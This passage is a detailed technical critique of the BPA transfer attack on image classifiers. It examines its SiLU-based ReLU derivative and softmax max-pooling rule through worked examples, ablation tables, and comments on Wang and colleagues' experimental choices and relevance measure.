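The smoothness of the SiLU rule is easy to defend. An attack moves the image by a finite distance, so ReLU's average slope over a step can be a better guide than its slope at a single point. For a unit just below zero, that average may well be 0.3 rather than 0. ConBP's rule is exactly the average of ReLU's derivative when random noise from a logistic distribution perturbs the input. But ReLU never falls and never rises faster than its input, so its average slope over any step lies between 0 and 1. The SiLU derivative is negative for inputs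 below −1.28 and exceeds 1 for inputs above 1.28. Its negative values therefore misdescribe the surrogate at every step length. They might still help against a victim model, but not because they describe the surrogate more accurately.

### An example with four units

A small network shows how a wrong derivative can point in a better direction. Suppose one input value x feeds four hidden units with weights 0.5, −1, 2 and 1, and the loss is the sum of their ReLU outputs. At the current x, the units have pre-activations (the ReLU inputs) of 2, 0.1, −0.5 and −3. Only the first two units are active, so the loss is 2.1.

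Each unit contributes its weight times the backward rule's value at its pre-activation, and the input gradient is the sum of the contributions.

| Pre-activation | Weight | True | LinBP | ConBP (β = 0.5) | SiLU rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.51 | −0.55 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
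| **Input gradient** | | **−0.50** | **2.50** | **0.91** | **0.43** |

(The ConBP entries add up to 0.92 only because of rounding.)

The true gradient is negative, so an attacker who follows it to increase the loss will lower x. All three substitutes are positive and would lead the attacker to raise x instead. For a small step, the true gradient gives the correct direction, since lowering x by 0.1 increases the loss to 2.15 and raising x by 0.1 reduces it to 2.05.

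For a step of 1, however, raising x increases the loss more than lowering it does. Raising x by 1 changes the pre-activations to 2.5, −0.9, 1.5 and −2, and the loss becomes 4.0. Lowering x by 1 changes them to 1.5, 1.1, −2.5 and −4, and the loss becomes 2.6. The losses differ mainly because the third unit, which has the largest weight, switches on once x has risen by 0.25. Raising x is better for steps larger than 0.3. Following the true gradient in smaller steps still lowers x, because the first step goes down and the slope then stays at −0.5 all the way to −1.

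This example uses numbers chosen to produce the effect, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs in a real network. It also can't be used to rank the three substitutes, since a sign-based attack takes the same step with all of them.

Starting the third unit at −2.5 instead of −0.5 separates the rules. A step of +1 no longer switches the unit on, and the better step is −1, which gives a loss of 2.6 against 2.5. LinBP's gradient is still 2.5 and ConBP's is 0.48, so both have the wrong sign, while the SiLU rule gives −0.29. The SiLU rule gets the sign right because its derivative shrinks quickly toward zero for negative inputs, so a unit that is far from switching on can't outweigh the active ones. The reversed gradients increase the result's magnitude but aren't needed for its sign, since clipping the rule to the range from 0 to 1 still gives −0.05.

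The example involves no second model, so substitute derivatives could in principle help against the surrogate itself. *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) argued this three years before BPA. It holds that ReLU's zeros wrongly block valuable information, and proposes a changed derivative, ADV-ReLU, for attacks on a model whose weights the attacker knows. A similar result comes from activation maximisation, which searches for the image that most strongly activates some part of a network. As in an attack, the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* reports that ProxyGrad reached higher activations by keeping ReLU in the forward pass and using the derivative of leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, in the backward pass. The substitute helped the search escape poor local optima.

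### Which ReLUs the attack changes

BPA changes only some ReLUs. Wang and colleagues expect zero derivatives to do more damage in late layers than in early ones. They also concede that the substitute gradients are imprecise, so they want to use them only where they matter most.

Wang and colleagues ran BPA with MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 to find the best ReLU to start from, changing that ReLU and every later one. Changing only the last position improved transfer considerably. As they started from earlier positions, success rates rose further and then stayed high for most victim models, although they declined slightly for a few, such as PNASNet. They chose position "3-0", the first in the third of ResNet-50's four stages.

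They made this choice using the same nine victims on which they report their results, which a real attacker could not do. This probably gave them only a small advantage, since success varied little over a wide range of positions. With LinBP on VGG-19, by contrast, changing too many ReLUs ruined the attack. ResNet-50's skip connections, which carry gradient past the changed branches, could account for part of the difference.

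The paper counts 17 ReLUs in ResNet-50, but the network applies ReLU 49 times: once after the first convolution and three times in each of its 16 residual blocks (after the block's first convolution, after its second, and after the block adds its branch to the skip connection). In the conference version by Wang and colleagues, the axis of the position study's plot has one starting point for the beginning of the network and then 3, 4, 6 and 3 for the four stages. These match the numbers of blocks in the stages, so the paper counts one ReLU per block.

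The likely reason is that torchvision, the standard PyTorch library of vision models, creates a single ReLU module in each ResNet-50 block and calls it three times. A program that lists the ReLU modules therefore finds 17, one in each of the 16 blocks and one before them.

This could affect the attack as well as the count. If the attacker replaces a block's ReLU module, the new rule applies to all three of its uses, including the one after the addition, which is on the skip connection's path. But Guo and colleagues changed only one of the two types of ReLU in each ResNet-50 block, apparently the type inside the branch. LinBP and BPA may therefore differ in where they change the gradient as well as how.

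Wang and colleagues also say that they follow LinBP in changing the last eight residual blocks, but LinBP starts at the first block of the third stage, which makes nine, since the third and fourth stages contain six and three blocks. The difference may come from the labels. Guo and colleagues call the first block of the third stage "3-1", while Wang and colleagues number the blocks in that stage from zero, so their "3-1" is the second block, where the last eight begin. One block should make little difference, given the plateau.

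### The ReLU rule on its own

BPA's 70.70% on DenseNet includes the effect of its max-pooling rule. To compare the ReLU rules alone, Wang and colleagues ran the same PGD attack on ResNet-50 with max-pooling unchanged. The last three victims in the table were trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on several other models to the training data.

| Victim | True derivative | LinBP | SiLU rule |
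|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 16.34% | 27.22% | 29.38% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 13.38% | 23.04% | 24.00% |
| DenseNet | 36.86% | 59.34% | 62.80% |
| MobileNet v2 | 36.12% | 59.74% | 61.82% |
| PNASNet | 13.46% | 22.68% | 24.98% |
| SENet | 17.14% | 33.72% | 34.96% |
| Inception v3, ensemble of 3 | 10.24% | 16.24% | 17.52% |
| Inception v3, ensemble of 4 | 9.46% | 13.58% | 14.38% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 5.52% | 7.88% | 8.90% |
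| **Average** | **17.6%** | **29.3%** | **31.0%** |

Both substitutes are far better than the true derivative, but they differ by only 1.7 points. LinBP's constant derivative of 1 achieves 87% of the SiLU rule's improvement.

The small gap is probably real. The SiLU rule does better on all nine victims, by 0.8 to 3.5 points, and with 5,000 images the sampling error on any one rate is at most about ±1.4 points. These nine results are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be, because all the victims are tested on the same perturbed images. Repeating an attack seems to change the results little, since three runs of unmodified MI-FGSM reported in the paper average 26.9%, 26.7% and 26.7% over the same victims.

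The gap is wider with MI-FGSM as the base attack. The SiLU rule alone averages 40.1%, compared with 35.8% for LinBP and 26.9% for the true derivative. The 1.7-point gap may therefore understate the SiLU rule's advantage, at least for attacks with momentum.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The LinBP row repeats the figures from the paper's main comparison, so they are for the complete method. Wang and colleagues describe that method as rescaling residual blocks, but they describe no rescaling for BPA. In the ConBP experiments on ResNet-50, this rescaling accounted for most of LinBP's gain. A cleaner comparison would test both rules on the same ReLUs, with and without rescaling.

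The SiLU rule may need less re-normalisation than LinBP. At a unit with an input of −1, it multiplies the gradient by only 0.07, where LinBP multiplies it by 1, so the gradient through a branch full of inactive units stays fairly small without rescaling.

Wang and colleagues also combined LinBP with BPA and reported a further improvement over LinBP, which complicates the ranking. A ReLU can't follow both the linear rule and the SiLU rule, so the combination must drop one or blend the two. The instructions they published with their code list a separate switch for each ReLU rule, and one example pairs the max-pooling change with the linear rule.

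The VGG-19 results suggest that the combination used the linear rule instead of the SiLU rule. VGG-19 has no residual branches to rescale, so a combination that kept the SiLU rule would be identical to BPA and should match its PGD average of 29.3%, but the combination scored 23.4%. If the combination does use the linear rule, then the SiLU rule is 5.9 points better on VGG-19 when both attacks also change max-pooling. On ResNet-50, the combination scored higher than BPA, 42.5% to 37.1%. Re-normalisation is the likely cause. Whatever the cause, the SiLU rule's narrow lead in the ReLU-only test does not show that it is better in general.

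### Does the dip below zero matter?

Wang and colleagues present the ReLU-only result as evidence that making the backward pass more linear is not optimal, and it does support that, with the reservations above. It doesn't show that a non-monotonic rule is better than a monotonic one, because the SiLU rule differs from LinBP's constant in several ways at once: it is smooth, depends on the input, passes back less gradient from inactive units, and dips below zero.

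ConBP shares the first three properties but lacks the dip, and it also beat LinBP, by 9 points in Zhang and colleagues' test on ResNet-50 with re-normalisation. This shows that a rule can beat LinBP without ever reversing a gradient, but the set-ups differ too much to conclude that ConBP is better than the SiLU rule. Wang and colleagues did not compare the SiLU rule with ConBP or any other smooth substitute for ReLU's derivative.

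Testing the derivatives of other smooth activation functions would not necessarily show whether the dip below zero in SiLU's derivative helps attacks transfer. GELU and Mish, the two most obvious candidates, also have derivatives that fall below zero (to about −0.13 for GELU). If attacks using them transferred equally well, the dip could still be either the cause or irrelevant.

Two simple controls would be more informative. One is the SiLU rule clipped to the range from 0 to 1, which removes only the dip and the overshoot. The other is ConBP with β = 2 instead of 0.5. Its curve is monotonic, has the same value and slope as the SiLU rule at zero, and never differs from it by more than about 0.11. If either control performed as well as the SiLU rule, non-monotonicity would be unnecessary, and the useful part would be the steep but continuous rise around zero.

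Replacing z with βz scales the SiLU rule horizontally. The peak stays at 1.10 and the low at −0.10, but their distance from z = 0 changes. At very large and very small β, the rule approaches the same two limits as ConBP's. BPA fixes β at 1, although the scale of the inputs differs between networks and between layers of the same network, so the effect of steepness is worth testing separately.

The closest comparison of substitute derivatives comes from network training. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, keeping ReLU in the forward pass and taking the backward derivative from each of eight functions in turn, including SiLU, GELU, Mish and ELU. It ran each configuration with five random seeds. The largest gains over ordinary ReLU came with ELU, SELU and a new function called B-SiLU. ELU's derivative in its usual form is exp(z) below zero,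 so it is never negative. B-SiLU's derivative is negative only for inputs below about −2.7, and it never falls much below −0.02.

The same study also tests NeLU, a rule that passes only reversed gradients through inactive units. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and α · 2z / (1 + z²)² for the rest, which is negative for every negative z. NeLU consistently underperformed on ResNet-18 and VGG-16. On two more modern networks, a small relative of ConvNeXt and a Swin Transformer, its best settings beat ordinary ReLU by only 0.1 and 0.2 points, within the reported spread between runs. Reversed gradients alone did little to improve training, while passing positive gradients through inactive units often helped a great deal.

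*Smooth Adversarial Training* reports a more favourable result for SiLU. A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples reached 36.9% accuracy under attack with a softplus derivative in the backward pass only, 38.7% with softplus in both passes, and 42.3%, the best result, with SiLU in both. However, the negative derivatives in the SiLU network are the true ones, because the forward pass also uses SiLU.

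Training results are an imperfect guide to attacks because a network's weights can adapt to the backward rule over many training updates, whereas a transfer attack applies its rule to weights already trained with the true derivative.

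## Softmax with temperature in max-pooling

BPA also replaces the derivative of max-pooling. ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, which comes right after the first convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU. Because it sits before all the residual blocks, no skip connection goes around it, and every path from the loss to the image runs through it. The layer moves a three-by-three window across the feature map in steps of two, which reduces 112 by 112 positions per channel to 56 by 56. The true derivative passes each window's gradient only to the position with the largest value, so at most a quarter of the positions receive any gradient, and fewer when one position has the largest value in several windows.

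Wang and colleagues wanted a rule that reflects the size of the activations and keeps the total within each window at one, so that it disturbs the gradient as little as possible. They chose softmax. If a window holds the values z₁ to zₙ, position i receives this share of the window's incoming gradient:

shareᵢ = exp(t · zᵢ) / (exp(t · z₁) + … + exp(t · zₙ))

The temperature coefficient t sets how strongly the rule favours the largest value. It multiplies the values, whereas temperature usually divides them, so t is the inverse of the usual temperature. When windows overlap, as they do in ResNet-50, the gradient at each position is the sum of its shares from all the windows that contain it.

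The table applies the rule to a two-by-two window.

| Value | Ordinary max-pooling | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.00003 |

The ratio of two positions' gradient shares depends only on the difference between their values. At t = 10, the setting for ResNet-50, a position 0.1 below the maximum receives 37% as much gradient as the maximum, a position 0.3 below receives 5%, and a position 0.5 below receives less than 1%. The gradient is therefore shared mostly between positions with nearly equal values. On their conference poster, Wang and colleagues illustrate max-pooling with sixteen numbers divided into four windows. At t = 10, the maximums of those windows would keep 70%, 98%, 84% and almost 100% of the gradient. The two largest values are 0.1 and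 0.0 in the 70% window, and 1.7 and 1.0 in the window where the maximum keeps almost all the gradient.

### The derivative of a smooth maximum

The softmax shares are the exact derivative of a known smooth version of the maximum, log-sum-exp:

L(z) = (1/t) · ln(exp(t · z₁) + … + exp(t · zₙ))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to zᵢ is t · exp(t · zᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials. The t cancels the 1/t in front of the logarithm, leaving shareᵢ. At this layer, BPA therefore uses the derivative of log-sum-exp pooling, evaluated at the activations of the unchanged network.

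Log-sum-exp is always larger than the maximum, by at most ln(n)/t. As t grows, the difference vanishes and the backward rule approaches that of ordinary max-pooling. If two positions tie for the maximum, the limit splits the gradient between them, while software normally sends it all to one. As t shrinks to zero, the rule approaches that of average pooling, which gives every position an equal share. In the example window, log-sum-exp outputs 1.03 at t = 10 and 2.00 at t = 1, while max-pooling outputs 1.0. Log-sum-exp at t = 1 would badly distort the forward pass, but BPA still uses max-pooling in that pass.

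The stop-gradient trick from the SiLU rule also works here. With the layer's output written as L(z) − stop(L(z)) + stop(max(z)), the forward pass returns the maximum and the backward pass differentiates only the first term. Subtracting the window's largest value before taking exponentials prevents overflow without changing the softmax weights. Otherwise, at t = 10, an activation of about 9 would overflow single-precision arithmetic.

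ReLU is itself a maximum, that of z and 0. Applying log-sum-exp to those two values gives (1/t) · ln(1 + exp(tz)), which is softplus with β = t. So BPA's rule for max-pooling is the same construction as ConBP's rule for ReLU. BPA's own rule for ReLU comes from a different smooth maximum, the softmax-weighted average:

A(z) = share₁ · z₁ + … + shareₙ · zₙ

For the two values z and 0 with t = 1, this average is z · s(z), which is SiLU. The shares themselves change when the values change, so the derivative has an extra factor:

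∂A/∂zᵢ = shareᵢ · (1 + t · (zᵢ − A))

The derivative of the softmax-weighted average is negative for any position more than 1/t below that average. At t = 3, the example window would receive 0.70, 0.40, −0.05 and −0.04, compared with 0.53, 0.39, 0.05 and 0.03 under BPA's rule. At t = 10, the two largest values would receive 0.93 and 0.07, so the largest gets a greater share than it does under BPA at the same t. The two rules are easy to mix up in code. A programmer who computes a softmax-weighted sum and lets the software differentiate it gets the version with negative values, unless the program treats the weights as constants.

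BPA therefore reverses some gradients at ReLU but none at max-pooling, where each input's share of the gradient lies between 0 and 1. The argument about truncated gradients does not require this difference.

The pooling rule is also easier to defend as a description of the surrogate. If we add independent random noise to every value in the window, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale 1/t, the probability that position i holds the largest value is exactly its softmax share. So the rule is the average of max-pooling's derivative under noise, just as ConBP's rule is the average of ReLU's. At t = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the value 0.9 overtakes 1.0 about 27% of the time. An attack's effect on neighbouring activations is neither random nor independent, so this is only a rough model of what happens over a step. But it gives a reason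 to send gradient to the second-largest value, which could become the largest if the image changed slightly.

### Choosing t

The softmax multiplies each activation by t before exponentiating, so the effect of a given t depends on the scale of the activations. For example, the values 10, 9, 2 and 0 at t = 1 receive the same shares as 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.0 at t = 10.

In a ReLU network, that scale is partly arbitrary. Multiplying all the values that enter the pool by 10 and dividing the weights of the layers that receive its output by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because scaling max-pooling's inputs by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The network's true input gradient is also unchanged, but BPA's gradient changes as if the attacker had raised t tenfold.

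Wang and colleagues use t = 10 for ResNet-50 and t = 1 for VGG-19. Larger activations in VGG-19 would explain the lower value, but this is a guess, since the paper gives no activation sizes.

Both surrogates normalise their activations before pooling (the instructions published with Wang and colleagues' code use the batch-normalised version of VGG-19), so one wouldn't necessarily expect a tenfold difference in scale. The networks also differ in their pooling layers. VGG-19 has five max-pooling layers at different depths, with non-overlapping two-by-two windows, and the same t applies to all five. Dividing t by the standard deviation of each layer's activations would remove the dependence on scale and make a setting easier to reuse on another network.

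Wang and colleagues tested values of t from 0 to 15 on ResNet-50, with MI-FGSM as the base attack. Success rates were lowest at t = 0, rose with t, and levelled off at around 10, the value they adopted. Even t = 0 beat unmodified MI-FGSM, as they point out, but these runs used the full attack, including the SiLU rule, so the pooling change may have contributed nothing at that setting. The proper baseline for the pooling change is the attack that changes only ReLU, which has an average success rate of 40.1% over the nine victim models.

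As t becomes very large, the rule becomes ordinary max-pooling, so success must also fall back to that 40.1%. The average is 47.0% at t = 10, so success must start to fall somewhere above 10. Since the plot stays high up to 15, the best value of t may lie outside the tested range.

Overlapping windows may partly explain the poor result at t = 0. With three-by-three windows and a stride of two, some positions belong to one window, others to two and others to four. If each window splits its gradient equally among its positions, those in four windows receive up to four times as much gradient as those in one. This adds a regular grid pattern to the gradient that is unrelated to the image.

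### The ReLU before the pool

In ResNet-50's backward pass, the gradient passes from the max-pooling layer directly to a ReLU. Wang and colleagues describe changing ReLUs only in the last eight residual blocks, so this earlier ReLU should keep its true derivative. If it does, it zeroes any gradient that the softmax rule assigns to positions where the activation is zero.

If the ReLU keeps its ordinary derivative, the softmax pooling rule can weaken the gradient instead of restoring what is missing. In a three-by-three window with one active position and eight zeros, ordinary max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the active position, and the ReLU lets it through. At t = 10, the softmax rule sends the active position only 25% of the gradient if its value is 0.1, and 95% if its value is 0.5. The rest goes to the zeros, where the ReLU cancels it. A window with nine zeros passes no gradient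 under either rule.

The combined effect is to share gradient among active near-ties and reduce it in windows that are barely active. The gradient weights within a window sum to one after the backward pass through the pooling layer, as Wang and colleagues intended, but not after the backward pass through the ReLU. Some of the benefit could come from reducing the gradient in barely active windows, but no experiment in the paper separates this effect from that of sharing gradient.

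Letting the cancelled gradient through doesn't seem to help much. One run in the study of ReLU positions applied the SiLU rule from the first ReLU onward, including the one before the pool. Success rates for most victims were about as high as when the changes began later, although that run also altered all the other ReLUs.

### Lp-norm pooling, an earlier substitute

Three years before BPA, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, also replaced the derivatives of both ReLU and max-pooling. They were concerned that an attack can fail for superficial reasons and make a network look more robust than it is. For example, an attack can fail because a perturbation changes which position in a pooling window has the largest value, so the gradient computed beforehand no longer describes the network.

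They measured how often this happens on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. A single FGSM step of 8/255 switched 20.6% of the max-pooling units, compared with 7.7% of the ReLUs. This is a good reason to smooth the pooling derivative, at least for attacks that take large steps. Fewer units switch between successive gradients in an iterative attack, because its steps are smaller.

For the backward pass, Lee and Chandrakasan used softplus in place of ReLU and Lp-norm pooling in place of max-pooling:

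N(z) = (z₁ᵖ + … + zₙᵖ)^(1/p)

This formula applies to non-negative values, which a ReLU always outputs. Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is (zᵢ / N)^(p−1). With p = 1, every active position receives the full gradient, and as p grows, the rule approaches ordinary max-pooling. At the default of p = 5, the positions in the window 1.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0 receive 0.69, 0.45, 0.001 and 0 times the gradient. The second-largest value gets more than under BPA's rule at t = 10, and the four weights sum to 1.14 instead of 1.

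The Lp rule has two advantages over softmax. It depends on the ratios between activations, so multiplying them all by 10 doesn't change how the gradient is distributed, and one p could suit networks with very different scales. It also assigns no gradient to positions with zero activation, so the ReLU before the pool has no gradient to cancel there. The BPA experiments don't include the Lp rule, which would be a useful comparison.

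In Lee and Chandrakasan's white-box tests, where the attacker has full access to the model under attack, the two substitutes together made little difference. On the small network at a budget of 4/255, they lowered accuracy from 19.50% to 18.41% under FGSM and from 2.55% to 2.54% under PGD. Changing p from 5 to 10 moved the results by less than 0.2 points in every test with an l-infinity budget. Accuracy under FGSM fell much more, from 21.90% to 15.87%, on a wide ResNet that has no max-pooling, so softplus alone caused that drop. The tests never changed pooling by itself, but they give little evidence that changing it matters much against the surrogate.

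### What the pooling rule adds to BPA

The max-pooling replacement clearly affects how well attacks work against victim models. Wang and colleagues ran PGD and MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 with the ReLU and max-pooling replacements, separately and together. The table shows their average results for the six ordinary victims and, separately, for the three that had ensemble adversarial training.

| Rules changed | PGD, ordinary | PGD, ensemble-trained | PGD, all nine | MI-FGSM, ordinary | MI-FGSM, ensemble-trained | MI-FGSM, all nine |
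|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 8.4% | 17.6% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 26.9% |
| Max-pooling only | 27.1% | 10.9% | 21.7% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 34.4% |
| ReLU only | 39.7% | 13.6% | 31.0% | 51.5% | 17.5% | 40.1% |
| Both | 46.6% | 18.1% | 37.1% | 58.0% | 25.2% | 47.0% |

The pooling change improves the attack on all nine victims, with either base attack and with or without the SiLU rule. Under PGD, it adds 4.1 points alone and 6.1 points with the SiLU rule. Under MI-FGSM, it adds 7.6 points alone and 6.9 with the SiLU rule. Neither replacement makes the other redundant, so they don't seem to have the same effect.

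Changing the ReLU derivative raises success rates more than changing the max-pooling derivative on ordinary victims. But on ensemble-trained victims under MI-FGSM, changing the single pooling layer works slightly better than changing the ReLUs in eight blocks. The difference is largest for the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2, where the success rate rises from 9.00% to 14.70% with the pooling rule and to 10.94% with the SiLU rule. The pooling rule spreads gradient over neighbouring positions, which blurs it slightly. A smoother perturbation may work better on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

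Most of BPA's lead over LinBP on ResNet-50 comes from its change to one max-pooling layer, which LinBP leaves unmodified. With PGD, BPA averages 37.1% and LinBP 29.3%. Of this 7.8-point difference, 6.1 points come from the pooling change and 1.7 from the SiLU rule. With MI-FGSM, the pooling change accounts for 6.9 of the 11.2 points. An attacker could add the same change to LinBP.

Wang and colleagues' combination of LinBP and BPA appears to pair the linear ReLU rule with softmax pooling. If so, the pooling change adds 13.2 points to LinBP with PGD, more than twice what it adds to the SiLU rule. That is surprisingly large for the same change to the same layer, so the combination may also differ from plain LinBP in some other way.

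The BPA paper gives no breakdown of this kind for VGG-19, which has five pooling layers and so applies the rule in more places. On VGG-19, BPA beats LinBP by 14.2 points with PGD. If the combination is what it appears to be, pooling accounts for about 8 of those points.

### Softmax against random replacement

A simpler way to remove zeros from the pooling derivative is to replace some of them with ones at random. Wang and colleagues compared this with the softmax rule, using PGD on ResNet-50 and leaving ReLU unchanged. They set the probability of replacing each zero to 0.3, which had worked best in an earlier test.

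| Victim | True derivative | Random replacement | Softmax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 16.34% | 14.52% | 20.26% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 13.38% | 11.94% | 16.16% |
| DenseNet | 36.86% | 37.52% | 44.66% |
| MobileNet v2 | 36.12% | 36.02% | 42.82% |
| PNASNet | 13.46% | 13.84% | 17.12% |
| SENet | 17.14% | 17.28% | 21.52% |
| Inception v3, ensemble of 3 | 10.24% | 10.34% | 13.20% |
| Inception v3, ensemble of 4 | 9.46% | 10.56% | 11.88% |
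| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 5.52% | 6.48% | 7.74% |
| **Average** | **17.6%** | **17.6%** | **21.7%** |

On average, random replacement did not help, although it removed nearly a third of the zeros. In the earlier test with MI-FGSM, it raised the average from 26.7% to 30.8%, compared with 34.4% for the softmax rule. Momentum may explain why it helped there, because a running sum of gradients averages out some of the randomness from step to step.

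Wang and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule works because it takes the size of the activations into account. In a window whose maximum is 1.0, random replacement is as likely to pick a value of 0.0 as a value of 0.9. But the two rules also differ in the share of the gradient they give to the maximum. In a three-by-three window, random replacement changes an average of 2.4 of the eight zero derivatives to ones, so the maximum receives only about 29% of the gradient, however far it is above the other values. Under the softmax rule at t = 10, a maximum well above the other values receives almost all of the gradient.

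A sharper test would keep the softmax shares but shuffle them among the non-maximum positions. This would preserve the maximum's share while breaking the link between share and activation at the other positions. The paper's closest experiment is the run at t = 0, where the shares don't depend on the activations and aren't random. It gave the lowest success rates of any t tested.

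## Why an altered gradient might transfer better

Wang and colleagues built BPA on the hypothesis that gradient truncation harms transfer because it makes the input gradient less closely related to the loss, and so a worse guide for an attack. If they are right, adding zeros should make transfer worse and removing them should make it better. They tested both changes on ResNet-50 and published the MI-FGSM results for each of the nine victim models.

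### Adding and removing zeros

To add zeros, they masked random values of the gradient as it passed from the network's third stage back to its second. To remove zeros, they turned random zeros in ReLU's derivative into ones. The table shows the average success rate over the nine victim models for different probabilities of changing each value.

| Probability | Gradient masked | ReLU zeros restored |
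|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.1 | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| 0.3 | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| 0.5 | 25.2% | 32.4% |
| 0.7 | 23.9% | 32.4% |
| 0.9 | 20.1% | 32.3% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 32.3% |

Masking has little effect on the attack's success rate until most of the gradient is gone. Masking half of the gradient lowers the success rate by 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the victim model. With nine tenths masked, the attack keeps three quarters of its original success rate. It collapses only at a masking probability of 1, when no gradient reaches the image.

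That last row also serves as a control, because an attack without a gradient should leave the image unchanged. Wang and colleagues say they used only images that every victim classified correctly, so the success rate should be zero. Five victims misclassify at most 0.02% of the images, but the three ensemble-trained victims misclassify 3.76%, 4.30% and 1.28%. A few points of the success rates on those three victims are therefore probably not due to the attack.

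The gradual decline before the collapse is consistent with noise. Masking with probability p multiplies each value by 0 or 1, with a mean of 1 − p, so the expected gradient gets shorter but keeps its direction. The noise around that mean has a relative standard deviation of √(p/(1 − p)), which is 1 at p = 0.5, 2 at p = 0.8 and 3 at p = 0.9. The average success rate falls by 1.5, 4.1 and 6.6 points at those settings. ReLU's own zeros fall on whichever units are inactive for the image rather than at random, so averaging over steps does not restore the missing gradient. We can therefore infer little about them from the masking experiment.

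The restoration experiment is better evidence. Turning zeros into ones raises the average by 5.6 points. Wang and colleagues write that the attacks do best when the derivative consists entirely of ones, but for MI-FGSM the average stays flat once the probability of turning a zero into a one reaches 0.5.

Restoring zeros with probability q gives an average derivative of 1 for positive inputs and q for negative ones. At q = 0.3, this rule gives 4.4 of the 5.6 points, even though it still jumps at zero. For the dispute over linearity and smoothness, this suggests that a backward rule can improve transfer without being constant or continuous.

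Truncation can't be the whole explanation, though. With the same base attack, the SiLU rule alone averaged 40.1%, and it passes back much less gradient from inactive units than a derivative of 1 does. If missing gradient were the main problem, restoring all of it should work at least as well. (The two experiments may have changed different ReLUs, which would weaken this comparison.)

Replacing zeros with ones in the ReLU derivative also makes the total gradient larger. If a fifth of the units in a residual branch are active, replacing half of the zeros triples the number of units that pass gradient, so the branch gains weight relative to the skip connection. LinBP needed re-normalisation to correct this. Part of the curve could therefore be flat because including more inactive units helps transfer while the heavier branches hurt it. Rescaling each branch's gradient to its original norm after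 the replacement would separate the two effects.

### Opposite trends in max-pooling

Wang and colleagues also restored zeros in the derivative of max-pooling. They report that success peaks at a probability of around 0.3, then declines but stays above that of ordinary backpropagation, with the same trends on all victim models. Their raw data for MI-FGSM do not support this.

| Probability | Six ordinary victims | Three ensemble-trained victims | All nine |
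|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.5% | 13.0% | 26.7% |
| 0.1 | 36.8% | 15.4% | 29.7% |
| 0.2 | 37.7% | 16.8% | 30.7% |
| 0.3 | 37.3% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 34.9% | 17.8% | 29.2% |
| 0.7 | 32.5% | 18.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 18.2% | 26.0% |

All six ordinary victims end below where they started, with SENet falling furthest, from 30.26% to 22.40%. All three ensemble-trained victims end well above where they started, and the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 rises from 8.68% to 14.18%. The average of the two groups rises and then falls, finishing slightly below ordinary backpropagation, and does not describe either group well.

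When random restoration uses a probability of 1, every position in a pooling window receives the full gradient, whatever its activation. On the ensemble-trained victims, this rule reaches 18.2%, close to the 18.8% of BPA's softmax rule. Taking activation sizes into account seems to add almost nothing there, so the benefit probably comes from spreading the gradient over neighbouring positions. Activation sizes matter more on ordinary victims, where the softmax rule reaches 42.3% and random restoration reaches at most 37.7%.

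The extra gradient is less of a confound for max-pooling than for ReLU. Restoration at probability q multiplies the total gradient in a three-by-three window by 1 + 8q on average, which is 3.4 at q = 0.3. This average factor is the same for every window, and every path to the image runs through this layer, so taking the sign of the gradient removes most of the factor's effect. The ReLU just before the pool makes the scaling slightly uneven, because windows with more active positions keep more of the added gradient.

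These gains also depend on the base attack. Random restoration did not help PGD, which is some evidence against the view that zeros are harmful in themselves.

### What the relevance measure shows

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure the damage from truncation directly. They define the relevance of a gradient g to the loss as the rise in the surrogate's loss after a step along g, divided by the step size:

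relevance = (J(x + ε · g) − J(x)) / ε

The BPA paper reports a relevance of 149.23 for ordinary backpropagation and 240.51 for BPA on 1,000 images with ResNet-50. It cites the higher value as support for the claim that non-linear layers weaken the connection between gradient and loss.

For a small step, the loss rises by approximately ε times the dot product of g and the true gradient, so

relevance ≈ g · ∇J(x) = ‖g‖ · ‖∇J(x)‖ · cos θ

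where θ is the angle between them. The measure therefore grows with the length of g as well as with its accuracy. Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Its relevance is 25. The vector (10, 0) points in a noticeably worse direction but has a relevance of 30, because it is twice as long. Shortened to length 5, it scores only 15. Doubling the true gradient raises its relevance to 50 without changing a single step of the attack.

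At equal length, no direction can beat the true gradient, since cos θ is at most 1. If ε was small, BPA's higher figure therefore means that its gradient was longer. From the two reported figures, its root-mean-square length over the images must then have been at least 240.51/149.23, or 1.61, times that of the true gradient. If the two gradients were typically 60 degrees apart, it would have been 3.2 times as long.

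Wang and colleagues do not give the value of ε. With a large step, the curvature of the loss would also affect the result, and BPA's gradient might point in a better direction over that distance. But the comparison would still be unfair, because the longer gradient moves the image further.

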